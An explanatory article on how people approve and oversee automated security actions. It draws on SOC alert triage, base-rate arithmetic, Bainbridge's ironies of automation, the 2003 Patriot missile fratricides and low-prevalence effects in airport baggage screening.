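# Human approval and oversight of critical automated security actions, and the skills it demands

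## What it means for a person to stay in charge of an automated security action

Human oversight of automated security actions is how people approve, watch or reverse what defensive software does to an organisation's computers and accounts. Such software was first used to detect break-ins, but it can now also respond to them by cutting a computer off from the network or locking a user out, faster than anyone can check whether the response is right. AI agents, which use a language model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out, can choose the response as well as execute it. The question of how people keep control of automated systems is older than computer security. Engineers and psychologists first studied it in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

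In most large organisations the work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the networks, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions.

### One alert, from detection to containment

In an invented but ordinary case, a program on an accountant's laptop opens a command window at 2.14 a.m. on a Tuesday and starts sending data to an internet address that no machine in the company has contacted before. Monitoring software on the laptop matches this behaviour to a rule and raises an alert. The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store that collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and links those that seem related.

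Triage comes next. It is the first decision on an alert, whether it is harmless, uncertain, or worth escalating. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier-1 analysts do the triage, tier-2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does the forensic work. The tier-1 analyst starts with one alert and must decide which surrounding evidence to check, such as whether the IT department scheduled an update for that night, whether any other machine has contacted the same address, or where the accountant last logged in from. There is little time for these checks, because analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day at operational scale, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026),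 and only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises.

Suppose the logs show that someone used the accountant's password from another country an hour earlier. The analyst escalates, and the question becomes one of containment: a response that stops an intrusion from spreading. The SOC can isolate the laptop. It can disable the accountant's account. If the intruder has also got hold of a service account (a login that programs use, not people) which runs the nightly backups on 400 servers, it can disable that too. The US standards agency's guidance, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), suggests that organisations consider letting their tools perform some containment automatically, for instance quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also recommends that incident handlers stay able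 to choose containment actions by hand, in place of the automatic ones or on top of them. (NIST files the disabling of breached accounts under eradication, the step after containment. Since it also stops an intruder from moving on, it counts as containment here.)

The consequences of a mistake differ greatly among these responses. If the laptop was healthy, an analyst reconnects it in minutes and one person has lost part of a morning. If the backup account was healthy, 400 servers go without backups, and possibly nobody notices until somebody needs one. A critical action is an automated action that is hard to reverse, reaches many systems or people, or changes who has access to what. Disabling the backup account meets all three criteria, and disabling the accountant's account meets at least the last. These criteria overlap with the factors NIST proposes for ranking incidents, which include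 the criticality of the affected asset, the functional impact and the recoverability.

NIST warns that intentionally delaying containment can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. Whoever supervises the response therefore has to weigh the risk of acting wrongly against the risk of acting too late, and a rule that simply requires more human checking addresses only the first.

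### In, on and out of the loop

A person can be in, on, or out of the loop of an automated security action. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. If the software proposes disabling a backup account, for example, the account stays open until an analyst agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and people at most audit the results later, perhaps in a monthly review of disabled accounts.

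In practice, the first two positions differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an analyst in the loop is asleep, busy or unsure, the account stays open and any intruder keeps access to it. With an analyst on the loop, the automated action stands unless the analyst intervenes, even if the action was wrong. The same SOC can sensibly use all three positions on the same night: out of the loop for quarantining known malware, on the loop for isolating a laptop, and in the loop for the backup account.

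These labels are not used consistently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) ranks SOCs on five levels, from Level 0, where analysts handle everything manually, to Level 4, where agents run the centre with minimal human involvement. At Level 2, tools propose a response and wait for explicit approval of critical actions, which fits the definition of a human in the loop just given. Yet the paper uses the term "human-in-the-loop" for Level 3, where agents carry out defined tasks by themselves and involve analysts only in exceptional cases. A claim that a product keeps a human in the loop therefore does not show whether it waits for approval before taking a critical action.

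### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

A single label also hides where in the process the machine does its work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer description, meant as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For the accountant's laptop the model comes out roughly like this:

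| Stage | Mostly manual | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The analyst opens login records and laptop logs one by one | Sensors and the SIEM collect them continuously |
| Analysing it | The analyst notices that the foreign login came an hour before the odd traffic | Software links the two events and scores the alert, or an AI agent writes a verdict |
| Deciding | The analyst weighs isolating, disabling or waiting | Software selects the response |
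| Acting | The analyst isolates the laptop from a console | Software isolates it |

No SOC of any size could do the first stage by hand. NIST advises organisations to use technical tools to filter large sets of events down to a subset that people can view and analyse. Human approval, where it exists, usually comes between the third and fourth stages, so the approver is formally in the loop but judges a summary whose contents software has already determined. If nothing in the first two stages fetched the accountant's travel calendar, the approver sees a login from abroad and suspicious traffic, and cannot tell that the accountant is at a conference and the traffic is a new payroll tool.

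Automating the last stage, carrying out the chosen action, may be risky even if that stage requires no judgement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty subjects shared a simulated control task with a computer. The experiment varied who monitored displays, generated options, selected one and implemented it, and made the automation fail several times. Automating implementation helped people most, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had been taken out of implementation recovered worse. This is weak support for any rule about SOCs, because the sample was small and the simulated task was not a security task. Still, the result suggests that analysts who never isolate a machine themselves will be slower to take over when the tool fails.

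### Why most alerts are false

The approver's difficulty has a second source, which is arithmetic. Consider a detector that watches 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real attacks. It has a catch rate of 99% (it flags 99 of every 100 attacks) and a false-alarm rate of 1% (it flags one of every 100 harmless events). Both numbers sound excellent. Of the 10 attacks it flags 9.9 on average, so about 10. Of the 9,990 harmless events it flags 99.9, so about 100. The analysts receive about 110 alerts, and the share of them that are real is

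9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09, or roughly 9%.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, and people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they judge a test for it is called the base-rate fallacy. Improving the catch rate barely helps. Even if a detector caught every attack, only about 9% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to about half.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real at a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a more realistic catch rate of 70%, the share would fall to about 58%. If the detector flagged one harmless record in 1,000,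 only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with a perfect catch rate. Axelsson worried that the security officer would then learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. His evidence for this came from power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet tested it in intrusion detection.

Field data suggest that the example above, if anything, understates the analyst's difficulty. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured network alerts at a working SOC. According to Ndichu and colleagues' summary, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a centre with 20,000 alerts a day would see two linked to true attacks. This is one SOC, and others will differ. Some of the remaining alerts are also correct, because they record attacks that failed or report a condition the organisation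 has decided to accept, such as an outdated program on an old machine that nobody can replace. The person doing triage handles these much like detector errors, by closing the alert.

In the 10,000-event example, a system that isolated a machine on every alert would cut off about 100 healthy machines to stop 10 attacks, which is the reason to have a person review alerts before the system acts. But an analyst who closed all 110 alerts unread would be right 91% of the time and would miss every attack the detector had found. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a reviewer, and the catch rate is a better measure. People also seem to get worse at spotting targets when the targets are rare, an effect that researchers have studied closely in baggage screening.

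### What automation does to the person who supervises it

According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts adapt to such a stream by using blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying on the tool's severity score. Relying on the score can become automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In the example, the tool marks the laptop alert as probably harmless, and the analyst closes it without opening the record of the foreign login, which is one click away. An analyst can also show this bias by taking the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Analysts find the bias hard to notice in themselves because most alerts are harmless, a tool that calls them harmless is usually right, and on most days following it does no harm and saves an hour. Automation bias is distinct from approval fatigue,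 the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many, mostly harmless, actions, and a reviewer can have either without the other. Researchers have measured approval fatigue among users of AI coding tools.

Loss of situation awareness is a separate problem. Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in, what that state implies and where it is heading. A person who runs a process by hand gains this knowledge from the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that manual operators in process plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has had no time to do this and decides on minimal information, as does an analyst who is phoned at 2.16 and asked to approve disabling an account.

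Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, built on observations of this kind to make a broader argument that applies directly to SOCs. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that mostly comes down to watching the system and taking over when it fails. Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Taking over requires skill, which decays without practice, and automation removes that practice. Operators learn how the process behaves only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching alone is not enough. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that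 the first generation of supervisors hides the problem because they learned to do the job by hand, and their successors will not have that skill. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies of process control and flying and has no data on security, so it is uncertain how well its argument applies to a SOC. A SOC also differs from a quiet control room because its alerts never stop. Bainbridge wrote that where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience during normal work. But tier-1 analysts overwhelmingly close harmless alerts and rarely get practice in containing a live intrusion. If AI agents take over triage as well, analysts also lose the routine practice and the apprenticeship through which tier-1 analysts become tier-2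 analysts. On this point, her argument looks stronger for a SOC that is about to automate than for one that has not.

Organisations install automatic decision-making because it is faster than a person and takes more into account, and then ask a person to check that it decides correctly. Bainbridge thought this impossible in real time, and training does not remove the difficulty. At best, she thought, the person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. She concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

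### Four conditions for an effective review

Whether a human check is effective depends on whether the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reject the action. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, so an expert with full authority but only ten seconds to decide is no better placed than a novice with an hour.

The reviewer needs to see the evidence against the proposed action and be able to trace how the system reached its proposal. A severity score or a one-line verdict is not enough, however accurate it is on average.

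At ten minutes each, the 110 alerts in the earlier example take more than 18 hours, over two full shifts, before anyone has contained anything. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response, and she would also automate shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Similarly, software in a SOC can isolate the laptop at once, which is easy to undo, and give a person time to decide what to do about the backup account.

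*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier laboratory work on what helps people detect attacks. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found in 2015 that general expertise helped people detect attacks in a simulated system, but that knowledge of the particular network mattered more for the accuracy of their decisions. In 2012, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real threats and another on alarms of which 12% were, then tested both on a set with 32%. The group that had seen more real threats in training caught more of them in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Only a tiny share of alarms in ordinary SOC work are true attacks, so the work is much closer to the 12% training condition, which suggests that time on the job alone will not produce good reviewers.

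Authority is the condition that organisations can most easily grant in writing. NIST recommends that they document all incident-response roles in their policies and give the people in those roles the authority their responsibilities require. In practice, the authority of the analyst on duty at 2.16 in the morning depends on whether they can refuse to disable the backup account without first waking a manager, whether the software stops when told to, and whether a wrong refusal will have worse consequences for the analyst than a wrong approval.

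## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

Air-defence crews face a decision much like the analyst's at 2.16 in the morning, but with less time and with lives at risk whichever way they decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, lists the main parts of a typical battery as a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station. The station was a van from which two people conducted engagements. Its software classified whatever the radar tracked, using rules that engineers had programmed. The crew supervised this software much as analysts now supervise automated containment, although it was not AI in the present sense.

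*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Engineers took the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where traffic is denser and mistaken identity more likely, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement by hand.

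### The Tornado, step by step

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a board of inquiry found about the next few minutes and the hours before.

Before take-off, ground crew checked the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. Its encrypted channel, Mode 4, passed the check. The board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. Its power supply had most likely failed without any indication in the cockpit, so the two airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

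The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft. The software compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Those criteria were broad, because they covered many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. A missing IFF reply was part of the test too. The battery sent a Mode 4 query and got no answer. It could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. (A power failure might have silenced Mode 1 as well. The board claimed only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.)

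The crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They had little to check it against because they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

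The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The two estimates may start from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and it fired. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed.

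It is unclear to what extent the crew chose to fire rather than failed to prevent it. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but its summary does not specify the battery's operating mode. Hawley counts reliance on automatic mode among the causes of both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". If the battery was in automatic mode, it would have fired even if the crew was still undecided when time ran out.

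### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired first. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, his radar-seeking missile damaged the battery's radar, and the military reported no US casualties. In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported after his death.

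After the Tornado shootdown, Hawley writes, commanders tried to add a check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This put a person back in the loop, using a switch intended for something else. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on White's F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

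US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In it, one battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery also detected the "missile" and concluded that it was under attack. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

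The two accounts disagree about what the radar detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's has some indirect support from a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In it, a reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery described operators seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real. This makes a false track plausible, but it doesn't show that one caused White's death. In both accounts, the system reported a missile that was not there, and the people overseeing it did not find out in time.

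### Which explanation fits

Faulty identification equipment best explains the Tornado's loss. The UK board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. But the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, so a missing reply was weak evidence that a track was hostile. IFF explains less about the F/A-18's loss, at least on Hawley's account, because the track did not come from a real aircraft that could have replied.

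Missing communications also contributed to the Tornado shootdown. The second shootdown suggests that better links alone are not enough, since by Central Command's account the batteries and the command centre were in contact and talked one another into the error. Two radars of the same type running the same software can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Both kinds of failure occurred again in December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg*, which uses a different weapon system, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link had been down for about three hours that evening, and that "expectation and false belief" that the link and IFF were working contributed to the error.

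The classification rules were at fault in the Tornado case, and the system misclassified something in the other case, whichever account is right. As with the intrusion detector, there is a base-rate problem, because the damage such errors do depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to only about one in 20,000 flights, but US Patriot units carried out just 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft.

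Rule-breaking by the crews is the explanation with the least support. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had followed procedures, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, however, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

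Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. That is fair, but the causes contributed in different ways. The IFF fault and the broad criteria produced a false classification, which was bound to happen occasionally among so many flights. The crew's job was to catch such errors. The evidence best supports the explanation that the Army had made them unlikely to do so, through its firing doctrine and training and by leaving crews without the information they needed. However, the Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes.

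### Drilled to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. He was troubled by what he called the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

Hawley argued that the trouble had begun years earlier, when designers automated what they could and expected operators to do the rest, without establishing what that was or whether people could do it. Bainbridge had described the same habit in process plants. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training and procedures did not reflect this. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the prevailing culture was one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system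 without question".

Crews trained for air battles the same way they trained to set up the equipment, by practising routines until they could perform them well. Their superiors took good drill as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's own inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement. The Army also assigned inexperienced soldiers to key posts, which made matters worse. Yet in Hawley's view, supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to know how the software produces its results and when it is likely to be wrong. Poor training and inexperience predictably led to automation bias. Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

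Hawley had a stake in the question, because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns vindicated him. The paper appeared in print only after the war, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). His analysis is also a retrospective case study with no better-trained crews for comparison, so it cannot show how many errors better training would have caught. The UK board still supports his main point. It found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their training covered recognising generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not cover identifying false alarms. It listed training and firing doctrine among the contributory factors.

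### What the Army changed, and what it did not

The main recommendations of Hawley's team were to redesign the crew's role so that soldiers, not the software, made the final decision to fire, and to raise the expertise of crews and command teams. Training would replace much of the drill with repeated practice on difficult cases, followed by useful feedback. The Defense Science Board wanted training scenarios to be confusing and to include surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Hawley also objected to routine postings that moved people on before they became proficient.

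The Army tried much of this. It revised the software and added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, where a better-informed team might take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. In a 2006 field test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". This is poor evidence against the new design, because the soldiers had not reached their training objectives, and testers scripted some events to work around their weaknesses. Nobody could tell whether the software, the new command arrangement or the crews had failed. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

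Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with several changes. It now accepted that the system could be wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change, and it had added oversight to the decision to fire. Trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system's classifications. However, courses were not much longer, most changes were additions to the old curriculum, and crews still did not stay in their posts long enough. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley did not report how often crews caught the system's errors before and after the reforms, so it is unknown how much the new training helped.

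Some of the remedies involved the aircraft. The commander who reviewed the UK board's findings recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either measure could alert the aircrew to a fault before a missile crew had to guess whether there was one.

### A veto that lasts seconds

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly lacked information, one of the four conditions for an effective review. They had the software's conclusion and one unanswered query, but the software had already used that query in its reasoning, so the crew had no independent check. As for skill, they had been trained for a different task from the one they faced.

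The role of time is harder to judge, because a crew can do much more in a minute than in ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery whether it knew of any friendly aircraft nearby, if the crew had learned to ask. In ten seconds a person can do little more than agree with the system. More time would have helped even if the crew had done nothing with it, since the track's classification would probably have changed. But people choose to wait only if they already doubt the display, and this crew believed that a missile was coming for them.

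They also had the authority to hold fire, at least on paper, but doing so wrongly could have killed them, while firing wrongly, as it turned out, brought no charge or discipline. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had authority too, but according to Hawley, the software carried out a different order from the one he gave. Having a few seconds to veto the system's next action is of little use to someone who does not know what that action will be.

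Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or loss of life. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, because people who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed. After White's death, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Crews therefore had to ask people outside the battery, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that. The batteries did not fire again during the war, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was not tested.

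## Airport baggage screeners and the rare threat

The Patriot crews mistook friendly aircraft for threats. Airport security officers who check X-ray images of luggage are more prone to the opposite error, letting a weapon through, because they see harmless bags all day and almost never a real gun or bomb. Their work is also more like a SOC's, because they are in effect doing triage. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless. If they suspect a bag, staff typically search it by hand and test it for traces of explosives.

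### Why people miss what they seldom see

Researchers call the share of images that contain a target its prevalence. Laboratory experiments on visual search usually set it at 50%, but *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% for airport baggage checks. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), twelve volunteers searched simulated baggage at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 1%. The 1% condition had 20 targets in 2,000 images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%.

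People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group found it again in 2007 with another baggage task. Volunteers missed about 20% of threats when half the bags contained one, and over 40% of the same threats when only 2% did, according to slides from ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained professionals also miss rare targets. WBUR (2011) reported a similar result for radiologists in a study of breast-cancer screening at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, but 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. Wolfe warned against taking 30% as the hospital's normal error rate,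 because the cases included many difficult ones. The gap between the two rates matters more, because it shows that the radiologists could find cancers they had missed in the clinic.

Security staff who watch live video have a similar problem. In simulated surveillance with several cameras, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

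### Sensitivity and criterion

A screener may miss a gun because it looks like a hairdryer, or because the screener wants more evidence before stopping a passenger. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every image gives the screener some impression of danger, that threats give a stronger impression on average, and that the screener says "threat" whenever the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the screener tells threats from harmless items. The criterion, written c, is how high the screener sets the cut-off.

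Both follow from the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A screener with a criterion of zero favours neither answer, and one with a positive criterion is reluctant to say "threat". The catch rates in the example below are close to those of the 2007 experiment, but the false-alarm rates are invented.

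| | Threats common | Threats rare |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate H | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate F | 10% | 3.1% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.87 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 0.81 |

This screener is exactly as good at telling guns from hairdryers in both columns, yet misses twice as many threats in the second.

The shift is reasonable in that it reduces total errors. If 200 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, a screener using the lower criterion misses 40 threats and stops 980 harmless bags, for about 1,020 errors. With the higher criterion, the screener misses 80 threats and stops about 300 harmless bags, for about 380 errors. Anyone who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore drift towards the higher criterion. But it avoids only about 17 needless searches for each additional threat it lets through, and no airport would accept that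 exchange if the threat were a bomb.

The experiments largely fit this account. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) describes the 2007 baggage result as a shift in criterion without a significant change in d′. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) also reports that the criterion changed with prevalence while d′ did not. When nearly every image contained a target, people missed very few targets and raised many false alarms.

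A single cut-off doesn't explain why people also answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare, so Wolfe and Van Wert added a quitting threshold, which governs how long someone searches before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this, reporting that people look at fewer objects per image as prevalence falls. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, published in June 2026, proposes instead that people disengage from the task. The cause matters because someone who never looked at the gun needs a different remedy from someone who looked at it and let it pass.

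Feedback also affects the criterion. In some experiments without feedback, such as those using coloured dots and threatening faces, people became more willing to call an ambiguous item a target as real targets became rarer, which is the opposite of what screeners do. SOC analysts soon learn when an escalation was needless, but they may not learn of a missed intrusion until months later, if ever, and this probably raises their criterion.

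### Threat image projection

Real bombs are too rare to keep airport screeners alert, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP), in which software merges a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as if the threat were real, and the system then immediately reveals that it was a test, whether or not the screener caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that TIP makes threats appear more often and provides feedback that screeners would otherwise hardly ever get. TIP also records the share of inserted threats that each screener catches.

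The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the EU's detailed aviation security rules, sets general principles for TIP and standards for its composition. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe how, at many airports, screeners whose recorded catch rate falls below a minimum under the EU rules must retrain and pass an image-interpretation test before returning to the screen.

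The evidence that inserted tests improve detection is weaker than their wide use suggests. Airports keep the insertion rate secret, but Wolfe and colleagues note that it is well below 50%, so screeners still work at low prevalence. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) added a probe task for people watching moving scenes. The detection gap between rare and frequent targets shrank, but only because people missed more of the frequent ones. A smaller low-prevalence effect therefore does not by itself show that people catch more threats.

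TIP also has limits as a measure. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of inserted threats, but when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to leave it. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the catch rate probably overstates how many real ones screeners would find.

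*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 88% on threat image projection (TIP), a test that inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags. The figures come from different tests, and neither measures the share of real weapons that gets through. TIP scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on TIP also tend to do well on the certification test. But a screener could catch every inserted threat by stopping every bag, so an airport also needs the false-alarm rate.

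### What else researchers have tried

Wolfe's group tested seven changes to the baggage task in 2007, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly and mixing frequent targets in with the rare ones. The only change that reliably raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between stretches of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly moved the criterion back.

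Frequent decoys helped people find a rare target only when the decoys and the target belonged to the same category. People looking for any tool were more likely to spot a rare one when other tools appeared often. But a water bottle in 44% of images did not improve detection of a gun that appeared in 1% of them.

Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in some simple tasks, where they knew they had pressed the key too fast, but not with realistic luggage images. Changing the question looks more promising. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked out the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not they thought a target was there. This sharply reduced the effect in three experiments of about 40 people each, without training. A SOC could try this by asking analysts which of the day's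 approved actions looked most dangerous, though the result may not carry over from images to lists of events.

Training can also improve sensitivity, which is better than moving the criterion because it can reduce misses without adding false alarms. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned 14 categories of harmless item rather than the appearance of weapons. They became better at telling threats from harmless bags in a simulated search. People who know what is normal can therefore detect a threat they haven't seen before. This agrees with Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's finding that knowledge of the particular network mattered more than general expertise.

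The rules on shift length have less support. The US Transportation Security Administration has limited screeners to 30 minutes at the X-ray at a time, which is close to the half-hour that Bainbridge gave for effective visual attention, but in 2015 the origin of the limit was still unclear. If a certification test contains many threats, a good score is weak evidence of how someone performs at work, where threats are rare. The Boston radiologists missed cancers at work that they could find when half the cases contained one.

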